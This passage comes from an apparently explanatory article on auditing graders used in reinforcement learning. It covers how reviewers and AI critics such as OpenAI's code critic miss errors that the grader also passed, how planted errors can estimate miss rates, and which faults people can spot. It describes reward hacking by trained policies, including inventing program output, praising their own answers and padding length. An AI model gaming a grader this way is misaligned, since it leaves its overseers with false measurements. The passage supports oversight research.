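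These reviewers were short of time, and experts with more time would probably do better. But reviewers auditing thousands of rollouts face similar time pressure.

If the same answers fool both the grader and the reviewers, an audit can miss most of the drift. Suppose the grader passes 60 of 100 bad answers late in training, and 50 of those 60 also fool the reviewers. The reviewers recognize only the other 50 as bad, and the grader passed 10 of these. They therefore measure the grader's false-positive rate as 20%, when the true rate is 60%.

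A developer can estimate how often reviewers miss errors by mixing answers with known errors into the ones they check. If reviewers miss 30% of the planted errors, they probably miss a substantial share of the real ones. That share may be even higher than 30%, because training, unlike a person planting errors, selects errors that get past a grader. A better test uses answers from late in training that a slower method has shown to be wrong.

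### Whether AI critics help

An AI critic can make reviewers faster by pointing to possible mistakes. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). It caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

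That is good evidence for using critics where a reviewer can confirm a reported fault, for example by running a test that makes the program fail. It is weaker evidence for using them to audit a grader, because the answers that matter most are those the grader has already wrongly passed. A critic built from the same model as the grader is likely to miss many of the same errors, and Kohli's results suggest that a critic built on another company's model would help less than a developer might hope.

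A critic that usually finds mistakes can also do harm when it reports none, because reviewers may then read less carefully and miss the same mistakes it missed. Reviewers can guard against this by recording one verdict before they see the critique and another afterward. The first verdicts measure the grader without the critic's influence, and the changes show how much the critic adds. Asking the critic for evidence that a person can check, such as a contradictory passage in a source, also gives reviewers less reason to rely on its opinion.

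### What a human audit can catch

People are good at noticing faults that are visible in the text. A reviewer needs no special training to see that a policy has started inventing program output, praising its own answers or writing only "Thought Process:". A program can measure the growth in answer length that often comes with reward hacking, and people can judge whether the extra text is useful. These faults also tend to recur across answers, so reviewers may notice them in a small sample.

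Reviewers can catch false claims that they can look up. Checking a quotation or a drug dose may take only a few minutes, but checking every claim in a long report could take hours. A developer with a limited budget could have reviewers check a few randomly chosen claims in each answer to estimate how common false claims are.

Errors beyond the reviewers' skill are much harder for them to catch. If a strong model's solution overlooks a case that the reviewer also overlooks, the reviewer will approve it. More time helps only if the reviewer is capable of finding the mistake. For some work, the developer can wait for an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, such as the result of an experiment the answer predicted. Otherwise, a low measured error rate may mean only that the reviewers and the grader miss the same mistakes.
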